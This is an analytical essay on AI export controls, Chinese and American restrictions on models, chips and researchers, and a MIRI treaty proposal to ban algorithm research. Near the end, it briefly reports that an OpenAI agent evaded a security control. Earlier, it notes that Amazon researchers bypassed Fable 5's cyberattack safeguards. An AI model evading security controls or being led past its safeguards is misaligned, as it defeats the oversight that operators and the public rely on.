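A trained model contains some of the know-how that went into making it, and models can increasingly do the same kind of work as their makers. People take their tacit skill with them when they leave or die, but a model's weights are stored in a file that can be copied. If a model has learned the practical skill of an AI engineer, anyone with the file can run as many copies as their chips allow.

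AI companies already use their own models to write code, and the MIRI researcher who estimated catch-up rates had substantial help from Claude. Models may learn these practical skills sooner than the judgement needed to choose a good research question, but that is only a guess.

If models did most of the research themselves, they could find better methods, which would produce better models, and so on. According to Epoch AI, the existing estimates are too uncertain to tell whether this loop would speed up or slow down. A shortage of chips might limit it, because methods that help only at large scale would still need larger training runs.

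The documents that Klaus Fuchs gave to Soviet intelligence supposedly did not convey practical skill. If an AI model had such skill, someone who stole its weights would get it in one theft, though they would still need chips to run the model and carry out its experiments. A company may find it easier to guard a single file than the memories of several thousand employees, but it loses far more if that file is stolen.

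Models that do research could also change which ideas get pursued. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Such methods would weaken a limit on compute more than other kinds of ideas would.

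## Controls on AI models and AI researchers, 2025–2026

If a model's weights contain some of its makers' know-how, a government can try to guard that know-how by controlling the weights. The United States wrote such a rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted two models for less than three weeks, and in November it returned to controlling chips. China has licensed exports of some algorithms since 2020, and has more recently tried to stop AI companies and their staff from leaving.

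### The rule on model weights

The American rule on weights was part of a much larger rule about chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused licences for countries outside a short list of allies. According to the National Law Review, the rule also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre was built around American AI chips.

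The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The exemption was sensible because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. But it also let a company avoid the rule by releasing a model's weights, much as an academic cryptographer in 1980 could avoid a secrecy order by publishing. The rule's fixed threshold would also have covered fewer of the capable models as methods improved.

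The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave companies 120 days, until mid-May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the announcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review warned in July that officials could start enforcing the old text without notice.

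The Bureau removed the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which acknowledges that the rule "has never been enforced". Companies may have changed some plans while they expected to need licences, but an unenforced rule cannot show whether licensing model weights would slow a rival.

The case for controlling model weights is still fairly strong, because one file contains so much of a developer's know-how. A licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, since it binds only the company that owns the file. However, the 2025 rule would also have imposed security conditions on some foreign sites that stored advanced models, which might have made theft harder.

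The US government still uses chip licences to restrict some model weights. Since January 2026, cloud companies that receive certain advanced Nvidia chips in China have had to promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

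Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the unpublished letter. Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

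The company attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

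Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company it needs a licence for something the published rules may not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

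Its legal basis was also uncertain. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown says the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and does not obviously justify restricting Canadians.

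The department also had to treat using a model over the Internet as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's control. It had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

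### Did the letter reach Anthropic's own staff?

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says so, and the letter applied to deemed exports. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees would not have needed an exemption if the first letter had left them out.

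| Date | Licence requirement for Mythos 5 | Licence requirement for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | All foreign persons, including Anthropic's employees | The same |
| 26 June | Trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees exempt | No exemption announced |
| 30 June | Lifted | Lifted |

For four days, therefore, a foreign engineer at Anthropic apparently needed a licence to use the safer version but not the one with fewer safeguards. As with other deemed exports, permanent residents were probably exempt.

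The letter restricted research by denying some researchers a tool and an object of study. It is less clear that it restricted their use of know-how. The passage Bloomberg quotes covers "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention training methods. On a narrow reading, a foreign researcher who had helped to build Fable 5 could use the same ideas on Anthropic's next model. Mayer Brown thought a broad reading might require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI systems, which would come much closer to restricting know-how. The government lifted the controls without saying which reading it preferred.

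It is also unclear how much work stopped. Anthropic mentioned no interrupted research project in its statements of 12 and 30 June. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* names three prominent staff members born outside the United States, but Reuters could not establish their citizenship. AI companies use their own models to write code, so losing the best one probably slowed some people down. But an interruption of two or three weeks would be hard to detect in the pace of a whole company's research.

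### What the government gained from the letter

A private letter can take effect within hours, while a regulation may take months, and this letter did stop access immediately. If officials believed that a foreign intelligence service could soon use Fable 5 to break into computer systems, they had good reason to act before settling every legal question.

It is much less certain that this kept a dangerous ability from anyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but even if it is correct, officials may have worried about what a better method of bypassing the safeguards would reveal.

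The government had more success in changing the company's behaviour. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions, another AI developer agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with a supposedly voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

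A drawback of such leverage is that, without published criteria, a company can't tell which ability will make its next model subject to control. The office of Rep. Sam Liccardo announced on 18 June that four members of the House, two from each party, had asked the department for its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

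Foreign customers also learned that an American official could cut them off overnight. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned that this would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depended on them. By the middle of 2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. Customers therefore had alternatives, but without a comparison from before June, it is unclear whether the letter drove anyone to them.

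Chinese developers continued to release models during and after the restriction. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and on 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. Developers usually spend months preparing such models, so these releases are weak evidence of how a short interruption at Anthropic affected its rivals. They suggest, however, that withholding two American models for a few weeks did not noticeably slow Chinese work.

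### Remote access to chips

The November rule restricts computing power. American rules already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in another country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop data centres in third countries from being used to get around the limits on shipments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

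Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

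At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in a little under six weeks, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the size of the largest training runs. The limit is so low that it would obstruct a company that wants to train a leading model in one rented data centre, but it leaves room for a good deal of research into better methods. Six weeks would be enough for the typical new method that Barnett projected for 2028. On the same projection, a cap might start to slow such work at 1,000 H100s, which is not far above the limit. However, the limit applies to each data centre, not to everything a company owns or rents.

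To make the limit harder to avoid by splitting up work, the Bureau treats data centres that are connected and work together as a single data centre, and counts all their customers from the restricted countries towards the same total. A company could still run separate experiments at several unconnected sites, or use chips it already had at home, but a single large training run is much harder to divide between sites.

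Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who controls those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. Exporters therefore cannot easily claim ignorance, but those with harmless customers also have to do more work. The rule separately requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. There is an exception for companies based in the United States.

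It is too early for evidence of an effect. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from the start of the rule, until February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### Why published algorithms fall outside American controls

Neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 measures restrict a researcher who publishes a better training method. A 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains why export controls seldom apply to basic algorithms. It covers the common international standards, but the American rules use much the same tests.

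Information normally needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed product to reach the performance, characteristics or functions that put it on the list. A basic machine-learning algorithm usually does not meet this test, even if the finished weapon system is controlled, because the same algorithm can be used to train a medical system, a translation program or part of a weapon.

Publication provides a second exemption, through the public-domain rule and, in the United States, the fundamental research exclusion. A company's secret training method qualifies for neither, but it is controlled only if it is necessary for a controlled item, and 4E091, the entry that dealt most directly with AI models, has been removed. Such a method may therefore need no export licence either.

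Data and finished models can be easier to classify. Raw data has many possible uses, but selecting and labelling it for a particular task leaves evidence of what the model is meant to do. SIPRI notes that arms producers often prepare their own training data or pay someone to make it specially for them. An official could reasonably conclude that pictures labelled to train a missile's guidance system are required for that missile. A general collection of text doesn't show an intended use in this way, even if a military planner later uses a model trained on it.

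Catch-all rules cover some items that are not on the control lists, including algorithms meant for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But when an algorithm is published, officials have no identifiable customer whose purpose they can check.

SIPRI would like governments to say more clearly which military uses of AI should trigger controls, and to consider adding specific technologies such as facial recognition to control lists. It accepts that controls on all widely useful data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Enforcement would also be difficult, because investigators may need to audit a company's computers to prove that a transfer took place, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

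### China's controls on algorithms, companies and people

China controlled algorithms more directly in 2020, when it began requiring export licences for several AI techniques, including methods for recommending content to individual users. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose success depended heavily on recommendations, so the requirement gave Beijing a say in any sale. By contrast, the American rule of November 2026 exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems.

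Naming a technique in the controls removes the need to show that it is required for another controlled product, but it doesn't stop competitors from using general methods that are already published. The licence requirement is more useful for a company's unpublished code and for the people who know how to make it work. It is easiest to apply when the whole company is for sale.

The Chinese government extended this approach to Manus, a company founded in China that had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps. After Meta agreed to buy the company at the end of 2025, the Chinese government opened a review of the deal. Officials reportedly barred the co-founders from leaving China during the review, and in 2026 the government ordered the companies to unwind the purchase.

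An order of this kind can return shares and stop further cooperation, but it cannot remove anything Meta's engineers had already learned from their new colleagues. The exit bans were better suited to that problem because they kept the founders in China, but they could work only because the founders were there when officials acted.

In May 2026, China also reportedly began requiring leading AI staff to get approval for foreign travel, and in September it reportedly extended the requirement to some of their relatives. These reports, like those of the exit bans on Manus's founders, are less certain than the export list or the order to undo the sale, which are official acts. New, wider exit rules have been in force since 15 September, which will make it harder to isolate the effect of the travel approvals.

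The case for controlling travel rests on tacit knowledge. A travel ban can keep an experienced engineer from joining a foreign laboratory, and it may protect unpublished results, but it cannot keep foreigners from using the weights and the many methods that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish. Restricting relatives' travel presumably makes researchers who are allowed out less likely to stay abroad.

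### Recruitment and early departure

Controls on people can encourage the departures they are meant to prevent. If only leading researchers need permission to travel, a promising young scientist has a reason to leave before the rule applies to her. A founder who expects to sell to a foreign company may register the startup abroad and move the whole team before it has anything valuable to sell. Manus's move to Singapore did not protect its sale, and other founders could conclude either that leaving is useless or that they should leave sooner and avoid returning.

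American controls raise a similar problem for foreign recruits. An employee who may suddenly lose access to the company's best model is less useful and has less reason to stay. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one interviewee warned that broad restrictions could "fracture teams" that depend on foreign engineers and researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June letter would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

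That prediction was made immediately after the order, and the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5 within two weeks. China's travel controls may also work against China, since a researcher who goes home might find it difficult to leave again. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing hiring and departures before and after each measure, preferably for both the researchers it covered and similar ones it did not. Until then, claims that either government has kept or lost many AI researchers through these controls are mostly guesswork.

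## A proposed treaty ban on AI algorithm research

The American and Chinese controls of 2025 and 2026 did not restrict published AI methods. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to go much further. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the full text of a treaty that would ban large training runs and much of the research that makes training more efficient. One of the four, Peter Barnett, also estimated how much compute past innovations had needed. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, condenses the treaty's fifteen articles.

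Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think that building it with present methods would probably end in human extinction, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims. They therefore propose a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to agree to this now.

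The treaty would have to meet a harder standard than earlier controls. Secrecy about nuclear weapons could fail to stop the Soviet Union and still be useful if it held back other countries. In MIRI's view, one superintelligence built anywhere would be a disaster for everyone, so the treaty would have to prevent anyone from building even one.

### Why the draft restricts research as well as computing

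A limit on computing power would be much simpler to enforce, and Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about restricting research. They give three reasons for doing it anyway. One is that better methods would steadily weaken any fixed limit on compute, at a rate they estimate to be threefold a year. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

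Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed fell steadily, governments could at least see their limits becoming less effective, but a jump might come without warning. Gundlach and colleagues' much larger estimate for the same design strengthens this worry, though it is partly offset because most of the gain appeared only in large training runs, which the treaty would ban.

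The third reason is that someone might find a quite different way to build AI that needs far less computing. The authors cite the fact that people learn from much less data than current models do as evidence that better methods exist. This makes a large improvement plausible, but it is weak evidence of how soon anyone will find one.

### The limits on training and chips

| Limit | Level | Effect |
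|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve any larger training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs that modify models made before the treaty |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

The Strict Threshold is roughly one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs so far, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. It is low partly to allow for improvements in methods that happen despite the ban. The proposed treaty needs a separate limit for existing models because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models. Governments could not stop people from using them,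 but might stop people from training them much further.

A company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the Technical Body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only methods on an approved list. The list would also help enforce the research ban, since an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But the list would catch only people who declared their training runs.

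Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors calculate that these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden group of that size could not easily train a forbidden model. A much lower limit on group size would be hard to enforce, because the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access allows Chinese companies about 47 times as much computing in a single data centre.

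If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, then after five years 16 chips could do training that takes nearly 3,900 today. The chip limit therefore depends on the research ban, but it does little to enforce that ban. Barnett's own study found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 past innovations he examined. A small team with legal, unmonitored hardware could still discover a lot, so governments would have to enforce the ban mainly by watching people.

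### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII covers four kinds of research. The broadest is work on training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". Another is research on spreading a training run across many sites, which might let a developer avoid the monitored facilities. The last two are research on better ways to manufacture AI chips and on designs for faster or more efficient ones. A data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same work and so be easier to hide.

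A Research Controls division within the Technical Body would classify restricted work as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not assist it by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", supplying tools or arranging collaboration. The list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and the authors want each government to be responsible for its part.

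A professor who explained a banned training method to her students would break this rule even if none of them used it. American export law does nearly the opposite, since publishing a method usually exempts it from control.

The draft doesn't specify which methods would be controlled and which banned. The division would set these categories later and could revise them, and in an emergency the head of the Technical Body could change them immediately for up to thirty days. This flexibility makes sense because any list written in 2025 would soon be out of date. But a researcher could not tell from the treaty whether her project was legal, whereas the Asilomar pause applied to named experiments.

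The arrangement also creates a secrecy problem that the proposal doesn't resolve. Every member state would send a representative to the division, which would review controlled research and rule on what was too dangerous to pursue. Those officials would learn from its rulings which ideas were worth having. Confidentiality rules would help, but officials who understood an idea would still know it when they returned home.

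### How Article IX would check compliance

Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. They could also track where those people worked and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI laboratories.

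The authors think this may be feasible because few people do the most advanced work. The last column below shows the interview workload implied by their rough estimates, assuming one interview per person and 250 working days a year.

| Group | Estimated number | What monitoring would involve |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building leading models | Probably hundreds | Inspectors could know each person and interview them repeatedly |
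| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 20 interviews every working day |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | 280 interviews every working day, or only a sample |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Monitoring companies would be more practical |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Individual monitoring would be impractical |

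Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by adding up 2,708 names credited on publications about six leading models, then allowing for companies that don't publish such lists. Scher (2025) had put the number at only 1,000 or 2,000 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier draft. Even 5,000 people would be a manageable number for two large governments.

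The smallest figure rests partly on a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing to build a leading model. He was describing people with the tacit skill to manage a very large training run. People who might think of a better algorithm are a different and probably much larger group, which may include students. Watching a few hundred experts could seriously hinder a secret attempt to train a giant model but would be much less likely to catch an unknown researcher with a new idea.

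Scher added that counting people helps only as long as people do most of the research. If AI models did it instead, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using a capable model for AI research, which he expected to be much harder. That is one reason the authors want to stop before such models exist. AI companies already use their models to write code, so the longer governments wait, the less likely it is that people will still be doing most of the research.

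The treaty's other checks would partly make up for these gaps. Governments would use their own spies and satellites. They would also protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer them asylum, which a scientist on a secret project who feared superintelligence might well accept. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

### The precedents it cites

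To support its limits on research, the draft cites the born-secret rule in the Atomic Energy Act, the deemed export rule, the American arms regulations, secrecy orders on patents and the Asilomar conference. It also cites two operations from the end of the Second World War. In the Alsos Mission, the United States and Britain captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. In Project Overcast, also known as Operation Paperclip, the United States hired German rocket engineers. The draft presents Overcast as evidence that a government can control experts by paying them well.

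The precedents for checking compliance come mostly from nuclear policy. They include the centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, the penalties for disclosure in the 1946 Act, and the interviews international nuclear inspectors may hold with people who run a facility. Scher compares the proposed auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at each American nuclear power plant.

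Scher and colleagues write that a precedent is valuable because "it demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated ...". Their account of cryptography needs this sensible caution. They describe the arms regulations as a means of preventing wider private development and use of encryption until 1996. The regulations did hold back products, but research flourished while they were in force.

### Where general research begins

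Article VIII allows research for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or building robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. This distinction is easier to apply to a finished product than to an idea. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, tested it mainly on translation. A committee might reasonably have approved that work as an application, and so allowed one of the most important general advances in the field.

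Under the proposal, researchers could ask the division for a ruling, and the division could revise the boundary as it learned more. That would help with honest mistakes, but a ruling made after publication would come too late. If the division instead banned anything that might turn out to be general, it would stop a great deal of useful work. The authors hope to do negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

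The halt would hinder some of the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Safety researchers often need to train models or experiment on capable ones, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Supporters of slower but continuing development therefore argue that a halt would delay progress on safety as well as the danger. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other approved work, so the effect on safety research would depend on how generously the Technical Body applied them.

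### Speech rights

A ban on publishing and teaching would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. Scher describes the law as unsettled, because the cases over the hydrogen bomb article and Daniel Bernstein's encryption code left no binding precedent. In response to people who call a research ban unthinkable, he says that governments already forbid some kinds of research and that AI researchers are used to a field with hardly any rules.

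That is a fair answer to the claim that no government could restrict research, but most of his examples involve weapons, dangerous materials or conditions on public money. A court would probably accept a ban on performing a hazardous experiment more readily than a ban on describing one. In AI, performing an experiment is hard to separate from describing it, because the experiment may consist of running a few pages of code, and one federal appeals court has held that code is speech.

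The authors suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Refusing public money would be legally safer than restricting publication, but it would have limited effect on the companies that build the leading models, because they pay for their own research.

### Secret projects and distrust

In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work. His main fear was that both governments would set aside some chips and a few top scientists before inspections began, each suspecting the other was doing the same.

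Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a project with many researchers and chips. They concede that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A secret AI team could also use permitted research as cover, just as the Soviet biological weapons programme used real medical work.

The draft is meant to avoid relying on trust. The United States and China would each run their own verification, receive everything the Technical Body learned and have a veto over its decisions. But the whole Executive Council would have to agree to a surprise inspection. While the two countries were its only members, either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have used its Security Council veto to block an investigation of its biological weapons. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

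Interviews have a similar weakness. The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which protects the researcher from foreign pressure. But a scientist in a secret state project might then have to answer questions in front of the government that employs her. Few scientists in that position would be likely to confess, though interviews could still reveal inconsistencies between people's accounts.

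Scher argues that a superintelligence would destroy its makers along with everyone else. If so, neither country would gain by cheating, but this would discourage a secret project only if both governments believed it. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would see an enormous advantage in building one first. The proposal includes sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes partly to deter such governments.

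### How the halt would end

Critics also complain that the draft has no plan for lifting its restrictions. It suggests some conditions, including a record over several years of solving safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. But it sets no test for any of these and leaves the details for later. The omission is defensible, since nobody can yet say what convincing evidence of safety would look like.

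The voting rules make the gap more serious. Amendments need consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary. The authors value this requirement because it makes the treaty hard to weaken, but it could also push a frustrated government towards leaving.

A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Its scientists would keep all their skills and any ideas they had not shared, so the other members would have to rely on chip controls again. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued building weapons despite sanctions.

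### The calls to slow down

Public support for stopping superintelligence does not necessarily extend to a ban on algorithm research. Scher and colleagues, in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, mention a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". They offer their treaty as an example of what such a prohibition could look like, but someone could sign the statement and still prefer to limit only chips and training.

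The companies' proposals are much milder. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would somewhat resemble Article IX's auditors, but they would have no list of banned research to enforce. Coordination on pace might in principle include holding back some methods, but it would not make it illegal to teach them.

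OpenAI went further with its own models that month. It paused training and some other uses of its most capable systems after one of its agents evaded a security control, the Press Trust of India reported. The pause applied to work on particular models, not to the publication of ideas. Some staff have sounded more alarmed than their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. Such a warning is a reason to consider a halt, but it doesn't show which research should stop.

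Companies and MIRI could still agree on some early steps. MIRI describes a path to adoption that begins with limited information sharing, research on verification and promises not to use AI for certain attacks. Secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next. Governments would negotiate binding limits on research only after that, so they could cooperate for years before deciding whether to restrict it.

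## Which precedents carry over to AI research

Scher and colleagues defend a ban on AI research by pointing out that American officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. Those orders show that a government can silence inventors, but strong cryptography spread anyway. Whether a precedent is a good guide to AI depends on what people in the older field lacked, how many of them could have found it, and who wanted the result.

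### The cases compared

| Case | What people lacked | Groups able to rediscover it | Commercial demand | Physical chokepoint | Target of the control | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and, at first, a design | A handful of state programmes | None for bombs, some for power | Reactors and enrichment plants | Design information and materials | Spread to more states, mostly through scarce material |
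| Cryptography research, 1975–1985 | An idea | A few small academic groups | Very little | None | Papers, patents and grants | Almost none |
| Encryption products, 1992–2000 | Secure software that was easy to use | Many programmers, few large software firms | Low, then rising fast | None | Exports of products and code | About four years for strong encryption in ordinary software |
| Biological weapons | Skill and good organisation | Many states, probably few terrorist groups | None for weapons, large for medicine | None that medicine doesn't share | Hostile purpose | Possibly fewer and worse programmes |
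| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Experience with a new technique | A small but growing number of laboratories | Little at first | None | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months |
| Bird-flu experiments, from 2011 | The right mutations and the skill to test them | At least two teams | Little | Secure laboratories, to some extent | Papers, then funding | Up to six months for papers, years for some new experiments |
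| AI training methods | Ideas, skill and compute | A few companies at full scale, many groups at small scale | Immediate and very large | Advanced chips | Mainly chips, and briefly two models | Too early to measure |

The counts of groups are rough because nobody kept them at the time. Even so, the longest delays came where governments controlled a scarce material, the products of a few large firms, or the money for experiments. Attempts to hold back a finished idea usually delayed it by months, or by a few years in the case of Britain's GCHQ.

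The comparison probably understates how well secrecy works, because the table can't include ideas that governments have hidden successfully. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about sixteen years, and there may be other secrets that academics still haven't found.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose that 20 groups are looking for the same idea and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any year. The expected wait for a discovery is then about one year. In general, the expected wait in years is W = 1/(N × p), where N is the number of groups still free to look and publish, and p is each group's yearly chance. If a government stops 10 of the groups, the wait doubles to two years, and if it stops 19, the wait is 20 years. (A stricter calculation makes each wait about 3 per cent shorter.) The 20-year figure is an average, and the last group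 would have an even chance of finding the idea within 14 years.

A control that covers half the field therefore achieves much less than one that covers nearly all of it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute supply. If discoveries were distributed in the same proportion as compute, a perfectly enforced ban in both countries would make the wait for a discovery a little more than three times as long. The actual delay might be shorter, because many past innovations needed so little compute that groups elsewhere could have found them.

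The same formula explains why researchers see little point in holding back alone. If one group in 20 withholds a result, the expected wait grows by only 19 days. Each group can truthfully say that another will soon publish the result, but if they all act on this, they all publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should set this excuse aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

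The formula assumes that the groups are equally good and work independently. In practice, they often wait for the same tool or earlier result, and then several succeed at once, as the Columbia and Paris physicists did in March 1939. Silencing most of them would add little delay, because the remaining group would get the same tool or result. Groups also differ in ability. If one laboratory had half of the field's total chance of success, silencing it would double the wait, as would silencing the other nineteen together.

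Another assumption is that each group's chance of having the idea stays the same from year to year. That chance usually rises as tools improve and related results accumulate. If the last free group's chance starts at 5 per cent and grows by half every year, that group will more likely than not have the idea by the end of the fifth year.

The formula also assumes that nobody leaks the idea. If one of the silenced groups already has it, and there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a spy, a departing employee or a careless remark will reveal it, that risk shortens the wait as much as four extra groups would.

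| Groups free to publish | Expected wait without leaks | Expected wait with a 20 per cent yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | 10 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 1 year 5 months |
| 1 | 20 years | 4 years |

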